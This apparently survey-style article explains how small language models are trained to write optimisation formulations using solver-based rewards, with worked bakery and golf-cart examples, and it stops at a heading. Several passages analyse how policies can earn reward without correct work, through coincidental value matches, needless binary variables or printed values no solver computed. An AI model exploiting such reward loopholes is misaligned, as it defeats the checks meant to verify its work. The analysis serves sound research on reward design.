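# Rewarding optimisation-modelling language models by the solver's objective value

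## What does the model have to produce, and what does the reward look at?

Optimisation modelling turns a practical decision problem into mathematics that a computer can solve. A hospital, shipping firm or factory describes what it has to decide, what limits it faces and what it wants to maximise or minimise. A specialist in operations research, the discipline that studies such decisions, restates this as variables, constraints and an objective. A program called a solver, such as the commercial products Gurobi and COPT, then searches for the best decision. Solvers are mature, so the harder part is usually finding someone who can write the mathematics. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a poll of Gurobi's users in which 81% held advanced degrees.

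Large language models can now do much of this writing, and several research groups train small models for it, partly so that a warehouse or factory can run them on its own machines. A common training method is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a program for a practice problem, a computer runs it, and the model earns a reward if the program returns an optimal value equal to a number stored with the problem. The basic version of this scheme checks nothing else about the mathematics. Training can therefore reinforce a program with the wrong constraints, or fail to reward one whose constraints are right.

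### From a word problem to a number

A small bakery makes a profit of 3 on each tray of cakes and 2 on each tray of bread. Every tray needs an hour in the oven, and the oven is free for 4 hours. The bakery has enough cake flour for 3 trays, and customers will buy at most 5 trays of bread. How many trays of each should the bakery make?

Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, divide the path from such a text to an answer into four linked elements: the problem in words, the modelling rationale, the solver code and the solver outcome. For the bakery, the rationale picks the decision variables, x trays of cakes and y trays of bread, and arrives at this:

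- maximise 3x + 2y (profit)
- subject to x + y ≤ 4 (oven hours)
- x ≤ 3 (cake flour)
- y ≤ 5 (bread demand)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The solver code states the same thing in a form that Gurobi can run:

```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB

m = gp.Model()
x = m.addVar(lb=0)                       # trays of cakes
y = m.addVar(lb=0)                       # trays of bread
m.setObjective(3*x + 2*y, GRB.MAXIMIZE)  # profit
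m.addConstr(x + y <= 4)                  # oven hours
m.addConstr(x <= 3)                      # cake flour
m.addConstr(y <= 5)                      # bread demand
m.optimize()
print(m.objVal)                          # 11.0
```

The outcome is the number 11. Operations researchers usually call the mathematics a "model", but "formulation" avoids confusion with the language model that writes it. Here, the formulation covers the variables, constraints and objective, together with the code that states them. It includes the code because, as Guan and colleagues point out, correct mathematics still fails if the program omits a constraint or reports the wrong value.

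A plan (x, y) is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and the feasible plans form the feasible set. For the bakery, this is a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). Profit changes at a constant rate in any direction, so at least one corner must be as good as any other plan. The profits at the four corners are 0, 9, 11 and 8, so the optimum is (3, 1), three trays of cakes and one of bread, and the objective value is 11. This is the result for one instance, meaning the problem with all its numbers filled in. A different oven or flour delivery would give another instance of the same formulation, with another optimum.

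The bakery problem is a linear program: the objective and the left-hand sides of the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. A mixed-integer linear program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, a Microsoft Research project that trains a small model for this task, write the general form as

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, with xⱼ an integer for every j in I.

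Here x is the list of decisions and c the list of their costs, A and b hold the coefficients and limits of the constraints, and I says which decisions must be whole. If I is empty, the program is linear. (Maximising profit is the same as minimising its negative, so the form covers the bakery too.)

The bakery's best plan happens to consist of whole trays, so requiring whole numbers doesn't change the answer there, but it often does in other problems. Guan and colleagues give the example of a golf course that must carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries 4 guests, a pull cart carries 1, and at most 60% of the carts may be golf carts. With whole carts, the minimum is 29, made up of 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts. A formulation that omits the whole-number requirement gives about 28.57, and comparing that with the correct 29 reveals the mistake.

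Some mistakes leave no such trace. Whether a mistake does depends largely on which constraints are binding. A constraint is binding if removing it would change the optimum of the instance. Without the flour limit, the bakery would make 4 trays of cakes and earn 12. Without the oven limit, it would make 3 trays of cakes and 5 of bread and earn 19. But the limit on bread demand is non-binding. Removing it leaves the optimum at (3, 1), and the solver still returns 11, because the oven already limits bread to 4 trays.

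Textbooks tend to use a slightly different definition, in which a constraint is binding if it holds with exact equality at the optimum. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) follows this convention. The two definitions agree for the bakery but can differ when variables must be whole numbers. At the golf course's optimum, 17 of 29 carts are golf carts, which is 58.6%, so the 60% rule has a little slack and is not binding by the textbook test. Yet removing the rule would lower the answer from 29 to 20, because the course would then use 20 golf carts and nothing else. The effect of removing a constraint is the more useful test for judging what can be learned from a returned value.

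### How the number becomes a training signal

This kind of training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed procedure decides whether an output is right, without a human rater. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a deterministic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, sometimes with a little extra for following the required format. The paper calls this kind of reinforcement learning the standard method for training language models after their initial training on text.

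The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a problem, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the average reward over many problems. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, including its reasoning, mathematics and code. For an optimisation problem, the checker runs the rollout's code and compares the resulting objective value with the label, which is the value stored with the problem. If the two agree within a small tolerance, the result is a value match. For example, Zhang and colleagues accept a returned value if its absolute difference from the label, divided by the label's absolute value plus one, is at most one in a million. The policy has no access to the label, which is used only to compute the reward.

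A reward of 1 does not by itself say how strongly to reinforce a rollout. On an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one a single success is worth a lot. Training algorithms therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than some baseline. The most common algorithm in this field is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem, collects their rewards r₁, …, r_G, and gives rollout i the advantage

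Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) does, so that a group with identical rewards does not cause a division by zero. The older algorithm PPO needs a second network to estimate how good an output ought to be. GRPO does without one, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) it often runs with many more samples per problem, because the advantage rests entirely on how a rollout compares with its peers.

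Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the bakery, the group size that Guan and colleagues use, and two of them return 11. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two matching rollouts each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58. The update makes the matching rollouts more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far the policy can move at once. If all eight rollouts return 11, or none does, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal in that step.

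A rollout that leaves out the limit on bread demand also returns 11, so it would receive the same +1.73 as a correct one. In the outcome-based form of GRPO, every token of a rollout (roughly every word or symbol) carries the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces the reasoning that omits the bread limit as strongly as the line with the oven constraint.

### Why a single number is attractive

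An alternative is to compare the policy's formulation with a trusted one line by line, as early work did. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 contest whose formulation task scored entries by converting them to a standard form and counting how many of the objective and constraint declarations matched the reference. This method can penalise a correct formulation, because one problem has many. For example, a correct formulation of the bakery problem could include a third variable for the total number of trays, and the extra declaration would have no match in the reference.

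*LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this variety, and the cost of having experts check each case by hand, as reasons for comparing only the solver's answer. That comparison doesn't depend on how many variables a formulation has or what they are called. Even the dual of the bakery problem passes, because it also returns 11. The dual is a companion program whose variables are prices on oven hours, flour and bread demand instead of numbers of trays.

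However, a value check accepts every correct formulation only if the problem fixes the quantity to report and its units. Zadorojniy and colleagues describe a plant that makes gearbox housings at a profit of $120 each and brackets at $90 each. Its best plan earns $780 per shift. If a formulation states the same profits in a currency worth a tenth of a dollar, its optimal production plan is the same, but it returns 7,800 and the value check rejects it.

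Training data is also easier to prepare for a value check, which needs only problems and their answers. Imitation learning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning here, needs a worked rationale and a reference program for every problem, and these tie the policy to one solver's programming interface. Guan and colleagues ran the reference programs for 3,000 existing problems once to obtain the labels, then discarded the programs. The policy trained on those labels averaged 60.5% across five test sets, against 59.4% for the same 7-billion-parameter base model trained on the full worked solutions and 42.3% for the base model with no further training.

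Those scores are also based on matching the objective value, with a generous tolerance of 5%, so they cannot establish that the formulations got better. The same paper gives more direct evidence from human annotators, who classified the errors in 516 sampled problems and found that the share of fully correct outputs rose from 51.6% to 63.4% after training. The reward evidently teaches some real modelling, but unevenly. Errors in the variables, such as a missing whole-number requirement, fell from 6.6% to 0.8%, while errors in the constraints fell only from 18.0% to 16.1% and errors in the objective hardly changed.

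Most research on these rewards reports results on some or all of four collections of problems, whose labels are not always right:

- NL4OPT grew out of the 2022 contest, for which Ramamonjison and colleagues collected 1,101 short linear-programming word problems.
- MAMO, by Huang and colleagues, has 1,209 questions, of which 652 are easy optimisation problems (EasyLP), 211 are harder ones (ComplexLP) and the rest concern differential equations.
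- IndustryOR consists of 100 practical scenarios from 13 industries, in five task categories and at three levels of difficulty, as *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) summarises it.
- OptMATH is a deliberately difficult set that includes nonlinear problems; Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, use its larger version, with 193 problems.

### What the number leaves out

The number 11 is of little use to the bakery's manager, who needs to know what to bake and may want to run the same program next month with new figures. The feasible set must therefore be the one her problem describes, and the objective must rank plans as she would. The formulation without the demand limit earned full reward on the original instance, but if she rents more oven time and has 10 hours, its solution will call for 7 trays of bread, two more than she can sell.

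Huang and colleagues justify value checks by assuming that a well-constructed formulation leads to an accurate solution, and that inaccuracies in a formulation "typically" lead to incorrect ones. The first assumption is fairly safe once the units are settled. The reward depends on the second, because training treats a correct number as a sign of a correct formulation, but "typically" leaves room for a wrong formulation to produce the right number. *PEARL* (2026), a recent training system, defends the value check by arguing that text alone does not reliably show whether a formulation is correct, and that errors typically become evident only when the code runs. That is a good argument for running the code, but it does not show that one run on one instance is enough.

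Estimates of how often a value match hides a wrong formulation differ widely. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call agreement with the label "only instance-level evidence" and report structural errors in up to 31.1% of the matching outputs of some language models. Zhang and colleagues describe the value match as a proxy for correctness. They had experts read 30 randomly chosen matching outputs from their own trained model, and all 30 were correct. Both findings can be true, because a sample of 30 cannot exclude an error rate of several per cent, and this one came from a single model on benchmarks the team had already cleaned by hand.

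## How do training pipelines turn a solver run into a reward?

Besides rewarding a matching objective value, most pipelines give partial credit for output that a machine can parse or run. Pipelines also differ in how closely the values must match, how many attempts count, and whether training needs a stored label. These choices determine how much reward a wrong formulation can still receive.

### Imitation before reinforcement

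The common ancestor of these pipelines, ORLM, uses no reinforcement learning. Its developers released it in 2024 with OR-Instruct, a semi-automated procedure in which a language model expands a stock of industrial cases into thousands of new problems, each with a worked formulation and a program. They then trained open models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to imitate these solutions. This supervised fine-tuning minimises

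−Σₜ log P(oₜ | x, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem and oₜ is the t-th token of its stored solution. The loss falls as the stored solution becomes more probable, whether or not its program works, so the model learns to copy a wrong constraint as faithfully as a right one. That matters here, because Ding, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *OR-R1*, citing ORLM's developers, put the accuracy of its synthetic data at only around 70%.

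A model trained to imitate worked solutions for one solver can also fail when asked to use another. Guan and colleagues retrained ORLM, which learns from solutions written for Gurobi, on their own base model, then asked it for programs in OR-Tools, a different solver library. It scored 4.9% on NL4OPT and zero on MAMO's easy problems. Their own policy had also trained only with Gurobi, but on outcomes instead of worked solutions, and it scored 77.6% and 84.8%, respectively.

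Later pipelines keep ORLM's problems but use them differently. Chen and colleagues largely follow the OR-Instruct recipe to generate problems, but keep only the text and an answer. Guan and colleagues extract labels from the 3,000 problems in OR-Instruct's public sample. Ding and colleagues use the same sample for a first round of imitation before reinforcement learning.

### Partial credit for code that runs

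Chen and colleagues describe their system, SIRL, as the first to apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to optimisation modelling. The prompt asks for three tagged blocks, containing the reasoning, the mathematics and a Gurobi program. A script extracts the program and runs it to obtain the objective value y. The run also yields an LP file, a standard text file that lists the objective, the constraints and the type of each variable, with the instance's numbers filled in. The reward is then a sum:

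- 0.5 if all the tags are present and in the right order
- 1 if the program executes
- 2 if y is within 0.01 of the label
- in a second stage of training only, a further 1 if the value is right and the LP file shows an "advanced" modelling technique

In SIRL's first stage, a well-formatted program that crashes earns 0.5, one that runs but returns a wrong value earns 1.5, and one that returns the right value earns 3.5. A wrong formulation can therefore earn 43% of the maximum without happening to return the right value. This partial reward is there for hard problems where no rollout matches the label. A pure value check would give every rollout zero, whereas SIRL still favours programs that run. But on these problems it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, so a formulation missing its difficult constraints earns the same 1.5 as one with a single wrong coefficient.

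Guan and colleagues leave out the execution term. They award up to 1 point for format (0.125 for each of four tags and 0.5 for the overall pattern) and 1 point for the right outcome, so a crash and a wrong value score the same. Format makes up half of the maximum reward, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the format term cancels out when every rollout earns it. In their training run, the format reward levelled off early while the correctness reward kept rising. Their labels can also be a status such as "infeasible", for problems with no valid plan and therefore no objective value.

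Whether training needs to reward code for running depends on what the base model can already do. The base model used by Guan and colleagues solved 42% of test problems with Gurobi before any training, so matches were common enough to learn from. It solved none with COPT, which appears less often in training text. The team therefore first fine-tuned the model on 100 programs translated from Gurobi to COPT, which served the same purpose as the execution term in SIRL and raised accuracy to 24–87%, depending on the test set. Reinforcement learning then added 0.5–5.5 points on each test set.

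### A bonus read from the LP file

SIRL's second-stage bonus rewards techniques beyond ordinary linear programming, which many realistic problems need. In one of the paper's examples, a factory has to make 2,000 units on up to four machines, each with a setup cost, a cost per unit and a capacity. Machine A costs 1,000 yuan to set up and can process 900 units. The usual formulation gives it a binary (0 or 1) variable y_A and adds the constraint x_A ≤ 900·y_A, where x_A is the number of units it makes. If the machine makes anything, y_A must be 1 and the setup cost enters the objective. This is an example of the big-M method, which uses a large constant to switch a constraint on and off. The cheapest plan costs 37,000 yuan. A formulation that ignores setup costs returns 35,200, so the value check catches the mistake in this case.

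A formulation with the right value earns the bonus if it contains binary variables, a big-M constraint or a nonlinear term, even when the problem does not need them. If a rollout for the bakery replaces the flour limit x ≤ 3 with x ≤ 3z, where z is an unnecessary binary variable, the formulation is still correct and the solver still returns 11. But the reward rises from 3.5 to 4.5, so training favours needless complexity.

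In other cases, the same bonus can distinguish a correct formulation from a faulty one. In another of the paper's examples, a company must move 1,800 units by truck, van, motorcycle and electric vehicle. It must make at least ten truck trips, and it may use vans or electric vehicles but not both. One output, from a variant of the training method, omits the either-or rule. The outputs all minimise pollution, and with or without the rule, the best plan is ten truck trips and 14 electric vehicle trips, which produce 1,000 units of pollution. The value check therefore gives the same result for both formulations. But a correct formulation would normally earn the extra point, because it would use a binary variable for the choice between vans and electric vehicles. The pipeline already has the LP file, which lacks the rule, but the reward uses the file only to detect advanced techniques.

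### From reward to update

SIRL converts rewards into advantages with REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO that, like GRPO, needs no second network. It samples eight rollouts per problem but normalises across a mini-batch containing rollouts for different problems. In simplified notation, token t of a rollout with total reward R receives

r̂ₜ = R·[t is the last token] − β·KLₜ, and Âₜ = (r̂ₜ − μ) / σ,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the mini-batch.

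The choice of comparison group affects whether training reinforces coincidental matches. Suppose that all eight rollouts for the bakery problem omit the limit on bread demand but still return the reference value of 11. GRPO compares these rollouts only with each other, so every advantage is zero and training does not reinforce the mistake. If rewards are instead normalised across problems, the eight rollouts get positive advantages because rollouts on harder problems failed, and training reinforces the omission.

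The term KLₜ penalises the policy for departing from a reference copy of itself. Many pipelines include such a penalty because reinforcement learning can push a policy so far from its starting point that its output degenerates. SIRL estimates the departure at each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference. The estimate is zero if the probability is unchanged, about 0.31 if it has doubled, and about 0.19 if it has halved. SIRL weights the penalty by β = 0.005.

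SIRL's "Partial KL" applies the KL penalty to the mathematics and code blocks but not to the reasoning. This is meant to let the policy explore different readings of a problem freely while still writing mathematics and code in a stable form.

### What SIRL's additions achieve

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 synthetic problems, labelled by a vote among a language model's own attempts. It scored 96.3% on NL4OPT and 90.0% on MAMO's easy problems, and averaged 62.1% over five test sets. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, averaged 61.0%, and ORLM averaged 46.4%. The comparison is only approximate, because Chen and colleagues corrected questions and answers in the test sets, particularly NL4OPT and IndustryOR, but took the other models' figures from original papers or reproductions. They also ignored errors in variable type when scoring,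 arguing that the variables in the affected problems represent quantities such as time, which could reasonably be whole or fractional.

Two ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, are more informative. Accuracy on the three harder test sets was as follows:

| Training variant | MAMO ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage reward, Partial KL | 62.1% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
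| KL penalty on every block | 58.3% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| No KL penalty | 57.8% | 29.0% | 27.5% |
| First-stage reward throughout | 55.0% | 27.0% | 26.9% |
| Second-stage reward throughout | 58.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

IndustryOR has only 100 problems, so each percentage point there is one problem, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs. The differences on ComplexLP are the most reliable. The bonus seems to help on hard problems, but it lowers accuracy on easy ones. When the team used the second-stage reward from the start, accuracy on NL4OPT fell from 96.3% to 92.2%. NL4OPT consists mostly of plain linear programs, so a drop is to be expected when the reward encourages unneeded techniques, although the paper does not check whether that was the cause.

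The KL penalty mainly keeps the policy's syntax correct. Without it, the share of OptMATH programs that ran and returned a valid result dropped from 88.1% to 72.5%. One failed program for the factory problem put the comparison "x > 0" directly in the objective, which Gurobi's Python interface does not allow. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, probably because most of the additional failures were on problems the policy would have got wrong anyway.

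### Several attempts with solver feedback

Human modellers rarely get a formulation right at the first attempt. They run it, look at the result and revise. Zhang and colleagues build this into training. In OptiMind-RL, the policy writes a program, receives the solver's output, including error messages and its own objective value, and may then revise the program. Training uses three turns. If a later response contains no new program, the previous one stands. The reward for the whole rollout τ is

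R(τ) = (C₁ + C₂ + C₃) / 3,

where Cₜ is 1 if the program standing at turn t runs and matches the label, and 0 otherwise. There is no separate credit for format or execution. A program that is right from the start and stays right earns 1, while one that becomes right only on the third turn earns 1/3. So does one that starts out right and is then spoiled by a revision.

Solver output can reveal errors even when nothing crashes. In one IndustryOR problem, a timber company buys wood each quarter and either sells it at once or stores it. The policy's first program charged a storage fee on every sale, including wood sold in the quarter of purchase. In winter, this turned a margin of 15 yuan per cubic metre into a loss of 55. The solver returned an optimal profit of zero because the best plan was to do nothing. The policy treated the zero as a sign of a mistake and removed the fee from immediate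 sales. This kind of repair works only if the wrong value looks implausible, because the feedback does not include whether the value matches the label.

Averaging the reward over turns matters mostly in comparison with rewarding only the final turn. Without hints in the prompt, rewarding only the last program gave 64.7% on IndustryOR at the first turn and 79.8% after five, possibly because the policy learned to leave work for later turns. The averaged reward gave 72.0% and 75.9%. But an ordinary single-turn reward gave 71.2% and 75.4%, and without hints it stayed within 1.4 points of the averaged reward across the three test sets. When the prompt included hints about common modelling errors, the averaged reward did better at the first turn on two sets and worse on the third.

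Zhang and colleagues also obtained large gains with a second base model, Qwen3.5-9B. They used a final-turn reward in that run, so the result is not evidence about averaging.

Most of OptiMind-RL's lead over SIRL has nothing to do with the reward. On the OptiMind team's cleaned version of IndustryOR, OptiMind-RL scored 72.0% at the first turn, against 49.3% for a later 32-billion-parameter version of SIRL. But OptiMind's base model already scored 66.2% before any of this training.

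### Agreement in place of a label

After the round of imitation on OR-Instruct problems, Ding and colleagues' system OR-R1 continues training on the test-set questions, without their answers. The policy produces a group of rollouts for each question, and the most common objective value among them serves as the label. The idea comes from *TTRL* (2025), which introduced it for reinforcement learning at test time.

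The full reward adds three terms, each worth up to 1. The format term is the fraction of six required fields that appear in the output, such as a heading for the constraints. The code term is 1 if the program correctly calls coptpy, COPT's Python interface. The voting term is 1 if the program's value equals the majority value, and runs that return no value don't count towards the majority.

Voting works if the policy is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Before OR-R1 was trained on the majority value, its single-attempt accuracy was 13 points below the rate at which at least one of eight attempts was right, so the policy could often solve a problem but not reliably. The training reduced this gap to 7 points.

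If a mistake is more common than the right answer, majority voting rewards the mistake. Suppose five of eight rollouts for the bakery problem leave out the flour limit and return 12, while three are correct and return 11. The majority value is 12, so if all eight earn the same format and code rewards, the wrong rollouts get an advantage of about +0.77 each and the correct ones about −1.29. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority can reflect a systematic error, and that reducing a group to one consensus answer discards information from the other rollouts.

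Over three training runs, OR-R1 averaged 67.7% on eight test collections, against 64.6% after imitation alone. An ablation shows that much of such a gain can come from rewards that don't compare objective values. Imitation alone gave 66.0%, adding the format and code terms gave 67.8%, and adding only the voting term gave 68.0%. All three terms together reached 70.8%, but almost two-thirds of that improvement came from MAMO's ComplexLP problems, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across the three main runs. The ranking of the reward terms is therefore uncertain. Because training used the test questions, the scores also measure adaptation to those questions and may not carry over to new ones.

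A successor, *StarOR* (2026), adds other signals to the vote. Its reward for unlabelled problems is a weighted sum of four signals: agreement on the objective value, successful execution, performance on synthetic test cases, and agreement on the structure of the formulation. The first and last still measure agreement, so an answer can score well on both despite a mistake if most candidates share it.

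### How close is close enough?

Two correct programs can return slightly different values because of rounding or the solver's own numerical tolerances. Every value check therefore needs a rule for what counts as equal. Write y for the returned value and y* for the label. A common rule in evaluation, which Chen and colleagues use for their test scores, is a relative error below one in a million:

|y − y*| / |y*| < 10⁻⁶.

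This breaks down when the label is zero, as it can be for a problem that minimises delays or shortages. Zhang and colleagues avoid the division by zero with

|y − y*| / (|y*| + 1) ≤ 10⁻⁶,

which behaves like an absolute tolerance for labels near zero and like a relative one for large labels. SIRL's training reward uses a fixed absolute tolerance of 0.01 instead. Guan and colleagues take the smaller of the absolute and relative errors and require it to be below 10⁻⁴ in training, but allow 0.05 in evaluation. The largest error that each rule tolerates, approximately, depends on the size of the label:

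| Rule | Label 0 | Label 11 | Label 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chen and colleagues, evaluation | undefined | 0.000011 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 1 |
| Guan and colleagues, training | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 100 |
| Guan and colleagues, evaluation | 0.05 | 0.55 | 50,000 |

SIRL's training rule is about a thousand times looser than its evaluation rule for the bakery example, but a hundred times stricter when the label is a million. Ding and colleagues define accuracy as exact equality and state no tolerance.

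The loosest rule can accept formulations with real modelling errors. In Guan and colleagues' worked example of the golf course, a formulation that allows fractions of a cart returns a value only 1.5% below the correct one. Their training reward rejects that formulation, but their evaluation rule accepts it.

Under very tight rules, by contrast, a correct program can lose its reward, especially if the pipeline reads the value from printed text. Rounding the result to two decimal places can introduce an error of up to 0.005, which is sure to pass under OptiMind's rule only if the label is about 5,000 or more.

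### Where the number comes from

A solver stores the optimal value in an object in the program's memory (as ObjVal in Gurobi). A pipeline can read the value from that object or from the text the program prints. Printed text is simpler to handle and works with any solver, but a program can print a number that no solver computed.

OptiMind computes its training reward from printed text. The stated conditions are that the program runs, a value can be parsed from its output, and the value matches, none of which requires a call to a solver. For evaluation, the OptiMind team inserts its own tagged print statement into each program and reads the value from there, a protocol it attributes to SIRL. In the SIRL paper, Chen and colleagues do not specify how the reward obtains the value. SIRL's second-stage bonus requires an LP file, and so a formulation that a solver can read, but the paper mentions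 no such requirement for the 2 points for accuracy.

Guan and colleagues tell the policy to print its answer in a fixed sentence, and their test harness collects both the printed output and the solver's logs. The answer reward also requires an "optimal" status. They do not say whether the harness takes this status from the solver, in which case a program must run a solver to earn the reward, or whether the fixed sentence is enough. The harness stops any program after ten seconds, so a correct formulation that is slow to solve earns no credit for its answer.

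Of the four, only OR-R1 explicitly rewards calling a solver. It rewards the value separately, though, and the paper describes no check that the value came from the solver call. The paper also does not specify how OR-R1 reads the value, though it discards results such as "No Best Solution", which look like printed messages.

The difference matters even when a program computes its answer. The bakery has so few sensible plans that a short Python loop could try them all and print the best value, 11. Under OptiMind's stated training rule, that program would earn full reward even though it contains no constraints that a solver could use.

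## Where do the labels come from, and how many are wrong?

Apart from OR-R1, which takes a majority vote during training, the pipelines described so far compare each returned value with a stored label. Few practice problems come with an expert-checked answer. Most labels come from running programs that language models wrote, so a mistake in a program makes its label wrong.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish two ways of making such data. A developer can start from a problem in words and have a language model formulate and solve it, but the answer may be wrong. Or the developer can start from a formulation, solve it directly with a solver, and have a language model describe the problem in words. The answer is then right for the formulation, but the description may not fit it.

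### Solving invented problems

OR-Instruct starts from problems written in words. According to *Step-Opt* (2025), it expanded 686 industry cases into 30,000 examples without catching modelling errors as they arose. Such errors can spread when new problems build on earlier ones. Guan and colleagues take their labels from OR-Instruct's programs. They found that the original programs behind a test set, MAMO's ComplexLP, gave wrong answers to several travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. In *LLMOPT* (2024), experts wrote some of the formulations and programs, and GPT-4 generated others whose correctness was uncertain.

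For SIRL, Chen and colleagues had a language model invent problems from the same 686 cases and judge whether each was realistic and consistent. The model then answered each problem in ten roles. It rewrote any program that crashed, and if the solver reported that no feasible plan existed, it had to rewrite both the mathematics and the code. The rule for infeasible results can produce wrong labels, because some problems really are infeasible. A correct formulation of such a problem counts as a failure, and only a formulation that drops or loosens a requirement can return a value.

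A vote among the ten responses decides the label. It uses four features of each response r, read from the solver's output and the LP file: the objective value O, the direction D (maximise or minimise), the number of binary variables B and the number of other integer variables I. If ψ(X) is the number of responses, including r itself, that share r's value of feature X, the score is

S(r) = √ψ(O) + √ψ(D) + √ψ(B) + √ψ(I).

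The response with the highest score supplies the label. (The general formula has a weight for each term, but Chen and colleagues set them all to 1.)

Suppose five responses attempt the golf-course problem, whose correct answer is 29 carts. All five minimise the objective and none uses binary variables, so each gets √5 for direction and √5 for the binary count.

| Responses | Value | Integer variables | Score |
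|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct ones | 29 | 2 | √2 + √5 + √5 + √3 ≈ 7.62 |
| Two that allow fractions of a cart | 28.57 | 0 | √2 + √5 + √5 + √2 ≈ 7.30 |
| One that omits the 60% rule | 20 | 2 | √1 + √5 + √5 + √3 ≈ 7.20 |

A vote on the value alone would end in a tie between 29 and 28.57. The extra features break the tie in favour of 29, partly because a wrong response also required whole carts. But none of the four features describes the constraints, so if three of the five responses had omitted the 60% rule, the label would have been 20.

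Chen and colleagues tested the method on the five test sets with a 7-billion-parameter model that had no special training. A single response was right 37.6% of the time on average. With five responses, voting on the value alone raised this to 42.2%, and the four-feature vote raised it to 45.0%. With ten responses, the figures were 44.4% and 46.3%. Most of the gain came from hard problems. On OptMATH, the four-feature vote among five responses scored 13.0%, against 5.7% for the value alone, while on NL4OPT the difference was less than one percentage point. These results show that a vote can often be wrong, but they don't give the error rate of SIRL's training labels, which come from other problems.

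The ten roles may also add less variety than ten distinct roles would, because several are rewordings of one another. For example, one is a "skilled" and another a "highly skilled" Python engineer who knows operations research and Gurobi. Responses to such similar prompts are likely to share mistakes.

### Starting from the instance

Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OptMATH*, start from the other end. They wrote generators for 53 types of problem, such as job scheduling and facility location, and produced over 600,000 instances. For each instance, the procedure is as follows:

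1. Gurobi solves the instance, which gives the label.
2. A language model writes a description in words from the formulation and its data, then criticises and revises it. This step is called back-translation.
3. A second model sees only the description and writes its own formulation and program.
4. The pair of description and label enters the training set only if the two optimal values agree.

A wrong label can remain in the data only if the description changes the optimum and the second model still returns the original value. Lu and colleagues checked a random 1% of the data by hand and judged 99.6% of that sample accurate. They also acknowledge that two different problems can have the same optimal value. For example, a pair passes if the description omits a non-binding constraint. The label is still correct for the description, but the original instance is no longer a faithful reference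 model for it.

Incomplete descriptions may also pass. Zhang and colleagues show a training problem with six jobs of two operations each, whose text omits which machine performs which operation. Every operation takes one unit of time, so a model that invents its own assignment could easily get the same finishing time.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which trains models of the DeepSeek-V4 family, still uses this method. It generates instances and discards those that are infeasible or whose best plan is to do nothing. It then writes descriptions of the rest and has a language model formulate each problem again from its description.

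Requiring agreement also discards good problems that the second model cannot solve. Lu and colleagues built their test set from rejected pairs, after further filtering. This makes the test set hard, but its error rate therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of the training data.

### Relabelling OR-Instruct

Zhang and colleagues repaired existing training data for OptiMind. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for missing numbers in 2,700 OR-Instruct problems. It flagged 180 as incomplete and filled the gaps with values that made the problems feasible. Experts then verified these values. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 64 solutions to each problem using hints about common errors, and the most common objective value became the new label. The new label differed from the old one for 602 of the 2,700 problems (22%).

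The 602 changed answers do not necessarily mean 602 wrong labels. At most 180 of them are for problems that o4-mini had flagged as incomplete, where filling in missing numbers changes the problem and so can change the answer. The remaining answers, at least 422, changed on problems that o4-mini had not flagged. In those cases the old program may have been wrong, the new majority may be wrong, or the text may allow both answers.

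This vote has the same weakness as OR-R1's when attempts share a mistake, and taking more samples can make it worse. If a model makes the same mistake in 60% of its independent attempts at a problem and is right in the other 40%, the wrong answer wins a vote among five attempts 68% of the time and gets an outright majority among 64 attempts about 93% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found that such mistakes are common, and that GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, made the same ones on related problems: it swapped the signs for inflow and outflow, left out capacity limits, and required whole numbers where the text did not. In one MAMO problem, regions with spare medicine supply regions that lack it. A detour through a third region can be cheaper than the direct route, but the model's reasoning was that shipping from one surplus region to another could only add cost, because no route has a negative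 cost. If most attempts contain this error, the vote will select a cost that is too high.

This is why the developers added hints before voting. Experts wrote them for each class of problem, and a good hint can correct the same mistake in all 64 attempts. But an unsuitable hint would push all 64 in the wrong direction, and the vote would not reveal it.

### What experts found in the test sets

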